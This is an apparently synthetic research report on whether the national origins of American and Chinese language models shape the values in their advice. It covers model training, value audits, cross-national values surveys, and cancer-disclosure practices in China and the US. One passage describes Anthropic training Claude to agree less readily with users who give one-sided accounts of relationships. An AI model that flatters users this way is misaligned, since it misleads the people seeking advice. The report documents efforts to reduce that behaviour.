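# Do the National Origins of Language Models Shape the Values in Their Advice?

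## The question and how a model comes to give advice

Large language models are computer programs that learn from text and produce it. People ask them for advice about illness, work, marriage, money and their parents, and much of that advice depends on values. American and Chinese companies build most of the popular models. If people in the two countries weigh values differently, the models might too.

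A man writes to a chatbot that his mother has cancer. Her doctor has told him but has not yet told her. She worries easily, and his sisters want to keep the diagnosis from her. He asks whether he should go along with them.

A model could tell him not to hide the illness from his mother, because it is hers, she has treatment to choose and perhaps affairs to settle, and keeping up the lie would take new lies every week. He could ask her how much she wants to know and let the doctor explain the rest. This reply puts honesty and the mother's independence first, even though she will be frightened and his sisters angry. A model could also tell him that he may wait, so that the family can absorb the news, talk to the doctor, and let her learn it in stages. That reply puts family harmony and protecting her from distress first, but she may miss decisions she would have wanted to make, and may discover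 that her children deceived her.

Both replies have serious defenders, and doctors themselves are divided. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) cites a study of 109 physicians in which Americans more often disclosed leukaemia directly, while those in India, Argentina and Brazil more often did so gradually or told a relative first. *CCBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models handle cultural norms in health questions, includes a Chinese norm that a person involves the family in health decisions and may leave the final decision to a senior relative. That norm is about who decides, which is slightly different from who hears the diagnosis, but it makes the advice to wait easy to understand.

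The son faces a value trade-off, a choice in which serving one value costs another. Most requests for advice involve such a trade-off, including far less serious ones. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), Chen, Choi and colleagues give the example of someone on an internet forum deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, which they interpret as a choice between fulfilment and stability. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) is an audit, a study that puts the same questions to several models and compares their answers. Its questions include whether to miss a religious festival for a career opportunity, and whether to report a relative who is harming people outside the family.

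The son also hasn't said what he or his mother believes. A model's default is what it recommends when the user has stated no values or preferences. A national difference would matter most in the default, since the user has supplied nothing that could override it.

Such questions are common. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, one in five said they used chatbots for medical advice and one in ten for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, the share for emotional support was one in five. Conversation records cover less but are more exact. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by the American company Anthropic, sampled conversations with the company's model Claude from March and April 2026, about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of them, users asked what they should do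 in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Anthropic notes that Claude's users are not a cross-section of any population, and neither set of figures covers people who use Chinese chatbots in China.

### From raw text to an answer

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and the larger models have hundreds of billions of them. Pretraining, the first stage, sets these weights. The company gathers a very large collection of text, and the network predicts each next word or piece of a word from what came before. If the text reads "the doctor told her the truth" and the network gave "truth" a probability of 2%, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Mathematically, the procedure lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is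 the probability the network gave to the actual next word.

After training on enough text, the network can continue almost any passage the way similar passages usually continue. It learns grammar, facts, and what people tend to write when a son asks about his mother's diagnosis. A country could therefore first influence the model through the training text, depending on how much of it is Chinese and how much English, which newspapers and forums it includes, and what censors had deleted before anyone collected it.

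A pretrained network gives poor advice. It may answer a question with five more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. All later training that shapes how the model answers is called fine-tuning. Companies train the network on examples of good replies and on ratings. A rater picks the better of two replies to the same question, and training then makes replies of the preferred kind more probable. If the company tells raters to reward respect for a patient's own choice, the model becomes more likely to answer "tell her". Without that guideline, a rater who grew up expecting families to shield their elders might prefer "wait". National influence could therefore also come from the raters and the people who write their guidelines.

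The rater can also be a model. Anthropic wanted Claude to agree less readily with users who described only their own side of a relationship, so it wrote artificial scenarios of that kind and had Claude produce two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude then graded how well the replies followed the company's constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 showed this excessive agreement half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic cautions that many things change between versions, so it cannot say how much the new training data contributed. Still, the case shows a company trying to change personal advice through a document written by people who live in particular countries.

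Chen and colleagues say that values can enter a model through its training text and through raters' judgements. They base this on earlier research and did not test either route in their own experiment.

In the last stage, deployment, the company puts the model into an app or sells access to it, usually with standing instructions that users don't see and filters on inputs and outputs. The country's law applies at this point. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) describes how China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to check inputs and outputs for legal compliance and political sensitivity. The same rules set standards for the people who label and rate training data, so legal duties can also apply earlier, during fine-tuning.

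The language of the user's question, or prompt language, can also shift a model's answer. The same model will draw on different parts of what it learned depending on whether the son writes in Mandarin or in English. An audit that questions Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English would therefore confuse the effect of prompt language with any effect of the builder's country.

### Three claims that need different evidence

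People who say that Chinese and American models "have different values" may mean that the models differ from each other, that each resembles the people of its own country, or that the country of origin causes the difference.

To show that American and Chinese models differ, an audit has to put the same questions in the same language to several models from each country. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash from the United States but only DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp from China, so any gap they found might be specific to DeepSeek rather than common to Chinese models. When they reversed the order of the two options in each dilemma, about 7.5% of the models' choices changed, so a gap of a few percentage points between two models may not reflect a real difference. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, used a stronger design for this purpose, with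 ten models from each country and twenty runs of each questionnaire under each condition.

Resemblance is harder to show because it also requires answers from people. Haslett and colleagues compared their models with 517 Chinese and 515 American participants on a questionnaire about moral concerns, and with 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents to the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of beliefs. They needed both national samples because a Chinese model might be closer to Chinese people than an American model is, yet still be closer to Americans than to Chinese people. Earlier work often lacked such a comparison. Haslett and colleagues point to a 2024 study in which Liu and colleagues found American models individualist and Chinese models collectivist. Their only human sample was 30 Chinese university students, whom they treated as a stand-in for Westerners.

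The problem is worse for advice. Researchers can get human answers to a standard survey from existing data, but to learn whether a model's reply to the son resembles Chinese or American opinion, someone would have to ask many people in both countries his question.

The causal claim is the hardest to establish. Models from different countries also differ in size, release date, mix of languages and commercial purpose, and comparing finished products cannot separate the effects of these differences. Good evidence would come from changing one factor and holding the rest fixed, for instance by testing one model before and after fine-tuning, or by training two copies of a network on different text. National origin could also shape a model's values without making them resemble those of the country's people. For example, a government might require companies to train in values that it prefers but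 most of its citizens do not share.

### What makes a model Chinese or American

In this report, a model's national origin is the country where the company or institute that built it is based. In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of who makes and uses downloadable language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) similarly sort models by the headquarters of the releasing organisation. They call this "an imperfect proxy" because it doesn't show the nationality of the people who did the work.

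The trouble extends beyond staff to training data. Companies in both countries collect text from the same public web, so their pretraining collections overlap. They also train models on the outputs of each other's models, a practice called distillation, which can pass habits of answering from one country's models to the other's.

The raters may live on a different continent from the company that builds the model. Wu and colleagues spent parts of 2019 to 2024 at eleven Chinese sites where workers label data, interviewed 192 people across the industry, and compared what they saw with published research on American firms. American and European companies often send this work to contractors in poorer countries. Chinese companies mostly send it to their own inland provinces, such as Guizhou and Shanxi, partly because strict data rules make foreign outsourcing very difficult. This evidence suggests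 that a Chinese model is more likely to have Chinese raters than an American model is to have American raters. However, much data labelling involves images, and few of these workers will ever have judged advice such as a reply about a sick parent. The Decoder's *Chinese AI firms build shadow workforce in Kenya* relays a report that Chinese firms also recruit Kenyans to label video.

South Korea's government had to decide what counted as a national model when it set up a contest to fund one. It accepted only models that a team had developed at home from design through pretraining, and it excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign systems, according to Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components*. Ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs to judge originality, among other things (Lee, 2026, *Naver Cloud, NC AI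 cut from national AI foundation model race*). The internet company Naver lost its place, which SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, attributes to Naver's use of vision and audio encoders from the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba. These encoders turn pictures and sound into numbers. Naver's model is South Korean by the location of the company's headquarters, but the contest's judges applied a stricter test.

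### Chinese models outside China

Naver could take those parts because Qwen is open-weight, meaning Alibaba publishes the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and anyone can download, run and fine-tune them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their high-end products. Fortune (2026) cites a finding by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese lab in almost every month of 2026.

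Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open models from November 2023 to March 2026, against 723 million for American ones. Chinese models took the lead only in the summer of 2025. By February 2026, 70% of newly published derivatives (versions adapted by other developers) were based on Chinese models. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41%. It attributes about half of all downloads over four years to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country, many of whom adapt and repackage other people's models.

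Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once may serve it to millions of people. Totals also vary by source. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported in August that Alibaba claims more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million for February 2026, which at the same pace would total a little over 900 million in six months. Growth may explain part of the gap, and Alibaba may count more models and websites.

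Figures for actual use point the same way and vary even more. They come from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many different models. China Daily's *Chinese AI models gain favor overseas* (2026) put weekly use of Chinese models there at 14.1 times that of American ones as of 27 July. Figures in Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) give a ratio of less than four for the week of 3 to 9 August, after American use had doubled in a week. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, though the data are OpenRouter's. Developers who compare models by price also differ from people with a question about their mother, most of whom open an app and never choose a model.

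The app may still run on a Chinese model. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a think-tank study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. The study found that 49.3% had a Chinese base, 35.9% an American one and 14.9% a South Korean one. A developer in Seoul who builds on Qwen gets the results of Alibaba's pretraining, and often of its fine-tuning, in the weights, but does not get the filters that Alibaba runs around its own chat service.

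## What values surveys show about people in different countries

Researchers mostly measure what people value with four questionnaires, which ask about different things and can rank the same two countries in opposite orders.

### How four questionnaires turn answers into national scores

The World Values Survey (WVS) is the largest values survey. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, had 290 questions, which interviewers asked face to face in most countries. National teams translate an English master version into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks, according to EUDAT's *World Values Survey Time-Series (1981-2022) Cross-National Data-Set WVS1-7v3.0*. Together with a European sister survey, the wave covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. Some questions resemble what people ask chatbots.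 Respondents say which qualities children should learn at home, whether making their parents proud has been a main goal in life, and how justifiable divorce and homosexuality are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

A national score is either the average answer or the share of people whose answers fall beyond some cutoff. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025), for instance, counts everyone who answers 1 to 4. The choice of measure can change how countries compare. If everyone in one country answers 5, while in another half the people answer 1 and half answer 9, both countries average 5, but the share answering 1 to 4 is zero in the first and 50% in the second.

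The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2) asks people to rate how well 36 statements describe them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). Six statements cover each of six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to contribution), loyalty, authority and purity. One authority statement is "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue". A person's score on a concern is the average of their six ratings, and a country's score is the average across its respondents. Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed the questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), using samples from 25 populations. Haslett and colleagues reused the American and Chinese samples. These matched each country's mix of ages and education levels, but they came from online panels, which miss people who are rarely online.

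Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, built his dimensions of national culture from questionnaires that IBM gave its staff between about 1967 and 1973. A country scored high on individualism if IBM employees there cared relatively more about personal time, freedom and challenge in a job, and low if they cared more about training, working conditions and using their skills. On a scale of roughly 0 to 100, the United States scored 91 and Japan 46. Mainland China was not in the IBM data, and the score of 20 usually given for it is a later estimate.

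The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people, often teachers and students, to rate more than fifty values, such as honouring parents and elders or choosing one's own goals, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale ran from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). He grouped the items into ten broader values and adjusted for each person's average rating, so that a score shows how important a value is to someone relative to the others. To compare countries, he averaged these scores and placed nations on separate cultural dimensions, such as personal autonomy versus embeddedness in a group.

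### Chinese and American answers

Anyone who expects Chinese respondents to prize obedience will be surprised by the WVS. Respondents choose up to five of eleven qualities that children should learn at home, and Americans choose obedience more than three times as often as Chinese people do. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) compares 24 countries, including these five:

| Country (survey year) | Obedience | Independence | Responsibility | Religious faith |
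|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (2018) | 6% | 79% | 79% | 1% |
| United States (2017) | 21% | 56% | 59% | 32% |
| Japan (2019) | 3% | 60% | 75% | 4% |
| Germany (2017–18) | 12% | 70% | 80% | 9% |
| Nigeria (2017–18) | 58% | 31% | 40% | 73% |

Chinese parents who didn't choose obedience may still expect it. Respondents could choose only five qualities, and 84% of Chinese respondents chose good manners, compared with 52% of Americans. Good manners may cover some of what an American means by obedience. Independence is also ambiguous, because a mother can want a child who studies and earns a living without help and still expect that child to consult her about marriage.

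Haslett and colleagues found that, as expected, Chinese respondents rated homosexuality, casual sex, abortion and divorce as less justifiable than Americans did, relative to each person's other answers. They rated corporal punishment as more justifiable. Part of the gap could come from differences in survey method. Americans answered online or by telephone, while Chinese respondents answered in person, and people sometimes give more conventional answers on sensitive subjects when face to face with an interviewer.

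Americans also disagree a good deal with each other. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of survey data, gives the unweighted answers of 2,596 Americans on divorce. The average is 6.6, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2.4. About half chose 7 or higher and one in seven chose 4 or lower, so the average is a poor guide to what any one American would say.

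The countries differ in another way on the moral questionnaire. In Haslett and colleagues' analysis of the MFQ-2 samples, Americans rated the care statements higher than those on any other concern, while Chinese participants rated care only about average and loyalty high. The care statements concern compassion for anyone who suffers, and several of the loyalty statements concern one's country, so these ratings are not evidence that Chinese sons care less about their mothers. The Chinese sample also varied widely. Individual Chinese participants resembled the Chinese average slightly less than individual Americans did.

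India differs from the United States most clearly on family. Atari and colleagues gave a draft of the questionnaire to 346 Indians and 494 Americans recruited online. Indians rated obedience to parents 4.29 out of 5 on average (standard deviation 0.98), and Americans rated it 3.23 (1.36). Loyalty to family averaged 4.30 among Indians and 3.25 among Americans. Caring for people who have suffered averaged nearly the same, at 4.22 and 4.21. The groups overlap even on obedience, and if the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen American would value it more than a randomly chosen Indian about one time in four. Neither sample represents its country, and Indians who take online surveys probably have more schooling than most Indians.

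### Individualist West, collectivist East

Many researchers summarise such results by calling Western countries individualist and Eastern ones collectivist. People in individualist societies expect personal choice to settle a decision, while people in collectivist ones expect duty to family and group to settle it. If this summary is right, people in Chicago should advise the son whose mother has cancer to tell her, and people in Shanghai or Tokyo should advise him to ask his sisters first.

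The best-known test of the contrast between an individualist West and a collectivist East is *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002), a meta-analysis that pooled many earlier studies. It treated individualism and collectivism as separate quantities, so a person could score high on both. On average, White Americans valued personal independence more and felt less duty to their groups than people in other countries. But they were no more individualist than Black or Latino Americans, and no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans. Among Asian groups, only the Chinese differed from White Americans by a large margin on both measures. The findings therefore give some support to a contrast between the United States and China, but much less to one between the United States and "the East" as a whole.

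It also fits poorly with the table above, where Chinese respondents choose independence more often than Americans. The studies in the meta-analysis relied heavily on students and asked about their own sense of independence and duty, while the WVS asks a broad sample of adults what children should learn. Both results can be right, and an auditor could report a Chinese-like model as individualist or collectivist depending on which result they used for comparison.

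Japan is the clearest counterexample. Its respondents chose obedience least often of all 24 countries and gave religious faith almost no weight. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* also scores Japan as the most individualist of ten countries on WVS answers, at 4.07 out of 5 against 3.52 for the United States and 2.55 for China. These scores are uncertain, however, because the paper labels its divorce question Q45 and its obedience question Q31, whereas the official numbers are Q185 and Q17 (IHSN's catalogue lists the second). If the paper used the data under the numbers it gives, its scores are based on different questions from the ones it names. The child-rearing answers support the same reading of Japan and don't depend on these scores.

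Hofstede's scores also have weaknesses. In *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (2002), Brendan McSweeney objected that employees of one company cannot represent a nation and that some samples were tiny, such as Pakistan's, which had 37 people in the first round and 70 in the second. Hofstede replied that IBM staff were suitable for comparing countries because they had the same employer and similar jobs, so they differed mainly in nationality. This argument supports the ranking of countries better than it supports inferences about family life, since the individualism questions were about work. Hofstede also warned against applying national scores to individuals.

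Grouping people by country also hides divisions that are obvious to those who live there. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, from the Policy Institute at King's, warns against equating country with culture and notes that conservatives rate loyalty, authority and purity much higher than progressives do. A model that sounds American might express the values of only one side of American politics.

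National averages also change over time. In the United Kingdom, the share of people choosing obedience as an important quality in children fell from 42% in 1990 to 12% in 2022, and in the United States it fell from 39% in 1990 to 21% in 2017. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who long led the WVS, argued that people who grow up in economic security give more weight to personal freedom, so values shift as younger generations replace older ones. Some of the fall must also come from people changing their minds, and surveys with different respondents each time cannot cleanly separate this from generational change.

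Most other countries have moved the same way. *Global Increases in Individualism* (Santos, Varnum and Grossmann, 2017) found that individualist values rose substantially in 39 of 53 countries and clearly fell in five, including China.

Audits therefore compare current models with fairly old answers. A comparison with "Chinese values", for example, usually relies on interviews from 2018. The eighth wave of the WVS began in January 2024 and is planned to end in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page. The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis has published Greek results from 2025, but the combined international data are not yet out.

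### Rating habits and actual advice

People also use rating scales differently. Chen, Lee and Stevenson, in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (1995), found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the middle of a scale more often than North American students, and that American students chose the ends more often. The MFQ-2 averages from Atari and colleagues show how much such habits could matter. Each sample had 205 to 207 people, and standard deviations are in brackets:

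| Country | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Average of all six concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 4.32 (0.64) | 4.11 (0.74) | 4.21 (0.61) | 3.91 |
| France | 4.08 (0.68) | 3.86 (0.74) | 3.88 (0.62) | 3.71 |
| Japan | 3.03 (0.77) | 2.66 (0.82) | 2.67 (0.66) | 2.73 |

Japan has the lowest score of 19 countries on five of the six moral concerns. Japanese people may care less about most of these concerns, or they may be less willing to say that a statement describes them extremely well. Subtracting each country's overall average roughly corrects for differences in how people answer. The gap between Nigeria and Japan then shrinks from 1.29 points to 0.11 on care, and from 1.54 to 0.36 on authority. Nigerians therefore still seem to give authority more weight, relative to their other concerns, than Japanese people do.

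Haslett and colleagues applied a stricter version of this correction to each person and each model. They replaced every rating *x* with *z* = (*x* − *m*)/*s*, where *m* is the average of that respondent's ratings and *s* is their standard deviation. Without this correction, a model that answers 4 or 5 to everything would resemble Nigerian respondents whatever its priorities. However, the correction also removes any real difference in how strongly people hold moral concerns overall.

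Atari and colleagues tested whether people with the same underlying level of concern respond to each statement in the same way across countries. Every concern except purity passed. The test can detect a statement that works differently in one country, perhaps because of translation, but not a habit that lowers every answer by the same amount, because that produces the same answers as weaker concern.

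Even a perfectly measured value may not predict advice well. Someone can rate both care and loyalty a 5, but their answers don't show which should win when a sister wants to hide a diagnosis. People also weigh things differently for others than for themselves. In *Differential Weighting in Choice Versus Advice* (1999), Kray and Gonzalez found that advisers leaned more heavily on the single most important consideration, while people choosing for themselves spread their attention across several. A woman who would put up with her own unhappy marriage for her parents' sake might tell a friend to leave. Similarly, a model could rate family loyalty highly on a questionnaire and still advise the son to speak to his mother.

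## How doctors, patients and families share bad news in different countries

Studies of medical communication make people choose between honesty and family, which values questionnaires rarely do. Researchers have asked doctors, patients and relatives in several countries whether to tell a seriously ill person the diagnosis and who should then decide on treatment, which is almost exactly what the son wants to know. The answers differ between countries, and also between doctors, relatives and patients in the same country.

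### What happens in Chinese hospitals

Chinese doctors who find cancer often tell the patient's relatives before, or instead of, the patient. This family-first disclosure can go on for months. For *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients* (2026), Hu, Zhao and colleagues interviewed 41 relatives of adults with cancer at five large hospitals in Jiangsu, a rich coastal province, between June 2024 and July 2025. Most were spouses or grown children.

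In the participants' accounts, a doctor gives the diagnosis to one relative, who usually contacts others. One participant called a brother at once to ask whether he knew anyone in medicine. Most also searched online or talked to people who had looked after a cancer patient. The family then judges whether the patient can bear the news. One participant worried about how it would affect a mother who already had mild depression. But some families told the patient. One parent told a college-age son, who could have worked out the diagnosis online, and a wife told her husband, a schoolteacher, because he made the family's decisions.

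When relatives disagree about whether to tell a patient bad news, the one with the most authority tends to decide. In one family, the eldest uncle opposed telling the grandmother, the brother who was paying for most of her treatment sided with him, and everyone else followed. In another, the eldest sister made the final decision, and the family told their mother.

The family also negotiates with the doctor. Relatives said that doctors pressed them to tell the patient, sometimes before surgery, but generally gave in. The family and the doctor may agree on wording so that everyone tells the patient the same story. They may first tell her that she has "a lump" or an inflammation, and they may describe chemotherapy as a medicine that helps the body recover.

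Many families later told the patient more. One waited until their mother was home after a successful operation. Others had to reconsider when the patient looked up the symptoms or the cancer came back. Some never told the truth, and one man died ten months after his diagnosis without hearing from his children what the doctor had said. The advice that the son may wait and let his mother learn in stages matches what many of these families did.

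Interviews with 41 volunteers can show how the process works but not how common it is. Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Family roles in informed consent from the perspective of young Chinese doctors*, surveyed 368 doctors aged 35 or under in 2022. They asked what the doctors would do about a serious illness when the patient had come with family:

| What the doctor would do | Patient under 60 | Patient 60 or over |
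|---|---|---|
| Tell only the patient | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Tell patient and family, unless the patient objects | 69.0% | 39.7% |
| Tell patient and family, even if the patient objects | 9.5% | 27.2% |
| Tell the family first and let them tell the patient | 16.1% | 29.3% |

Most of these doctors would tell a younger adult about the illness directly unless someone asked them not to. But if relatives asked them to hide it for the patient's own good, 73.4% would cooperate, and 79.6% would do so when the patient was 60 or over but still able to make decisions. The doctors recruited one another online and averaged only 3.3 years of clinical experience, so older colleagues may behave differently.

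Many doctors defer to families against their own judgement. Hu and colleagues cite a survey of 190 medical staff in Nanjing, in which 134 supported telling patients directly but 137 left the decision to families in practice, so at least 81 were in both groups.

So what Chinese doctors do is an unreliable guide to what they value. Hu and colleagues attribute the practice of telling the family first partly to the Confucian emphasis on family harmony, but also to high treatment costs, scarce resources and doctors' wish to avoid conflict. Among the doctors in Xu and Yuan's survey who would make sure that relatives knew about a younger adult's illness, 17.8% said their main reason was to avoid disputes and blame, while 41.4% said it was that serious illness affects the whole family, which therefore has a right to know.

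### Comparing countries and ethnic groups

The most detailed comparison took place inside one American county. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread through the body. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the doctor should say that the patient would probably die, and who should decide about life support:

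| Group | Tell the patient it is cancer | Tell the patient it is probably fatal | Patient decides on life support |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family, but the groups disagreed about whether the patient should also know. Most Korean Americans (57%) and 45% of Mexican Americans wanted the family to decide about life support.

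Ethnicity predicted the answers better than anything else the researchers measured, including education and income. But it still predicted individuals' answers poorly, since nearly half of the Korean Americans would have told the patient about the cancer. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and had more contact with English speakers would have told the patient, compared with 60% of the rest. The first group also had more schooling and higher incomes, which may explain part of the gap.

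General scores for individualism would not have predicted these results. Oyserman and colleagues' meta-analysis found that White Americans were no more individualist than Latino Americans and no less collectivist than Koreans. Yet in Los Angeles, both Mexican and Korean Americans differed sharply from European Americans over a cancer diagnosis. Japanese respondents look individualist in the World Values Survey, but Xu and Yuan list Japan among the places where families take part in medical decisions. A model's general individualism score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would answer the son.

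*Disclosure and Truth in Physician–Patient Communication* (Rao and Torres, 2007), the study of 109 physicians mentioned earlier, compared doctors across countries and found that Americans were the most direct about leukaemia. *Doctor–patient communication has a cultural dimension* (Rao, 2010) quotes an Indian doctor who would fit the news to the patient's strength. The doctor would tell a strong patient that cancer was one of several possibilities, but with a weaker patient would take a relative aside. A Brazilian doctor spoke of using "half-truths".

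The study averaged about 27 doctors per country, who described what they would do with an imagined patient. Their answers are better evidence of what doctors in each country consider normal than of how often they do it.

### How American practice reversed

Western doctors also hid bad news for most of their profession's history. *Truth Telling in Culturally Diverse World* (Jotkowitz, Glick and Guzendheit, 2023) quotes Hippocrates telling physicians to conceal most things from the patient. In 1883 the American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes compared truth to medicine and said a patient should get only as much of it as is good for him. The American Medical Association's 1940 code of ethics told doctors to give notice of dangerous developments to "the friends of the patient", which is close to family-first disclosure. Some physicians dissented, such as Worthington Hooker in the nineteenth century,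 who thought lying to patients was wrong and doubted that the truth harmed them.

In 1961, a survey by Donald Oken found that 90% of American physicians did not routinely tell patients they had cancer. A main reason was fear that patients would lose hope, according to *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice in Two Megacities* (Li, Walker and Nie, 2025). Chinese relatives give the same reason today. Dennis Novack and colleagues later gave Oken's questionnaire to 264 doctors at a university hospital and reported in 1979 that 97% preferred to tell the patient. The two surveys covered different doctors, but that could hardly explain so large a change.

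Law and politics contributed to the reversal. Li and colleagues point to court cases in the early 1970s about informed consent, the rule that patients must understand and agree to their treatment. The encyclopedia article *Information Disclosure, Ethical Issues of* credits the patients' rights movement and the new field of bioethics. It treats as a landmark the American Hospital Association's 1972 "Patient's Bill of Rights", which gave patients a right to complete information about their diagnosis.

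China's history also complicates the usual contrast. Nie (2012), in *The Fallacy and Dangers of Dichotomizing Cultural Differences*, describes a Chinese tradition, at least 26 centuries old, of doctors telling patients directly that they were dying. Nie, a bioethicist who first trained in Chinese medicine, suggests that modern Chinese concealment may come partly from the West, where concealment was then the norm. His evidence includes biographies of famous physicians, which are a better guide to what the biographers admired than to what ordinary doctors did, but it still undermines the claim that telling patients is foreign to Chinese culture.

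### What Chinese law says

Chinese law now requires medical staff to inform the patient, but in some cases they may inform the family instead. According to Xu and Yuan, a 1998 law on medical practitioners was the first to require consent for surgery. Article 1219 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires medical staff to explain the illness and its treatment to the patient. Before surgery or other special treatment, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain the patient's explicit consent. If explaining this to the patient is impossible or "inappropriate", they must explain it to close relatives and obtain their consent instead. The Physicians Law of 2021, in force since March 2022, contains the same rule.

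Neither law defines "inappropriate", so a son who says that the news would crush his mother may give her doctor a reason to use the exception. Xu and Yuan note, however, that no provision expressly allows doctors to hide an illness because the family asks. Nearly three-quarters of the doctors they surveyed after both laws took effect would still have agreed to such a request.

Hospital paperwork also moves decisions from patients to relatives. Li and colleagues interviewed patients, relatives and staff in Beijing and Tianjin in 2018, before the Civil Code. Hospitals there usually had patients name a proxy on admission, and doctors then consulted the proxy even if the patient could decide. Earlier Chinese studies they cite found that families signed 49% to 70% of consent forms, while patients alone signed 23% to 30%.

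### What patients say they want

Hu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research in mainland China in which 89.6% of cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, but 50% of relatives chose to conceal it. The first figure combines six studies with 1,692 patients, and the second combines five with 1,156 relatives. The figure for relatives is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 33% to 67%), but even if only 33% conceal the diagnosis, the share willing to disclose it is well below the share of patients who want to know. *Results of a psychosomatic training program in China, Vietnam and Laos* reports that 98% of patients in Western countries want to know their diagnosis. On this evidence, patients' wishes differ much less between China and the West than practice does.

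Surveys probably overstate somewhat patients' wish to know their diagnosis. Researchers cannot easily ask a woman whether she wants to hear about a cancer her family is hiding from her, so their samples are likely to overrepresent patients who already know or suspect what they have.

The same person may also answer differently as a relative and as a patient. Li and colleagues interviewed 13 patients, 14 relatives and nine medical staff. Most patients and relatives thought it generally appropriate for families to control information, because they believed the truth could harm patients. But when asked what they would want if they were the patient, most participants in all three groups said they would want to know, because they themselves were strong enough to take it. If most people think this, relatives must often underestimate the person they are protecting. This fits Kray and Gonzalez's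 finding that people weigh things differently for others than for themselves.

Patients who want to know about their illness may not want a doctor to tell them everything at once. One patient hoped to learn "slowly, very slowly", and from her family, because a doctor announcing a terminal illness seemed to her like a judge passing a death sentence. A few others preferred not to hear distressing details unless knowing them would help their treatment.

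Whether advice counts as "Chinese" therefore depends on which Chinese people it is compared with. If a model told the son to be honest with his mother, its advice would match the views of most Chinese patients and most of the Nanjing medical staff, but conflict with what about half of relatives do. An audit that used hospital practice as its only standard would classify this advice as Western.

### The dispute over family consent

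Ruiping Fan, a philosopher in Hong Kong, defends the family's role on principle. He contrasts Western self-determination, in which the patient has the final say, with an East Asian principle of family-determination, in which patient and relatives should reach a decision in harmony. He assumes that what is good for a patient is partly objective, so that people who love her can judge it, and does not depend only on what she wants. Li and colleagues summarise this line of thought as holding that Chinese culture is centred on the family, so decisions the family makes together for the patient's good suit Chinese medicine best.

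Other defenders of withholding a diagnosis argue that a frightened patient may stop eating, refuse treatment to spare the family its cost, or even commit suicide. One man told Li and colleagues that his uncle stopped eating when doctors suspected stomach cancer, then asked for food as soon as he heard it was only gastritis.

Li and colleagues respond mainly by describing the results of concealment. One woman's husband told her that infusions would cure her acute leukaemia, and she refused a bone marrow transplant after each course of treatment. More than a year after her diagnosis, she discovered how ill she was and then accepted the transplant. Other patients felt betrayed, or alone with questions that nobody would answer. The medical staff said that bad news rarely hastened death or led to suicide. However, the study was small and included only patients who had learned their diagnosis,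 so it could not include anyone whom concealment had spared distress until they died.

Larger studies also give little support to the fear that telling patients the truth harms them. Hu and colleagues cite a review of 23 studies in which telling patients about their cancer did not worsen their overall quality of life, and fully informed patients had more vitality. Part of that difference may exist because patients who were already doing better were more likely to be told. The families in Jiangsu, for example, often waited for good results before telling the truth.

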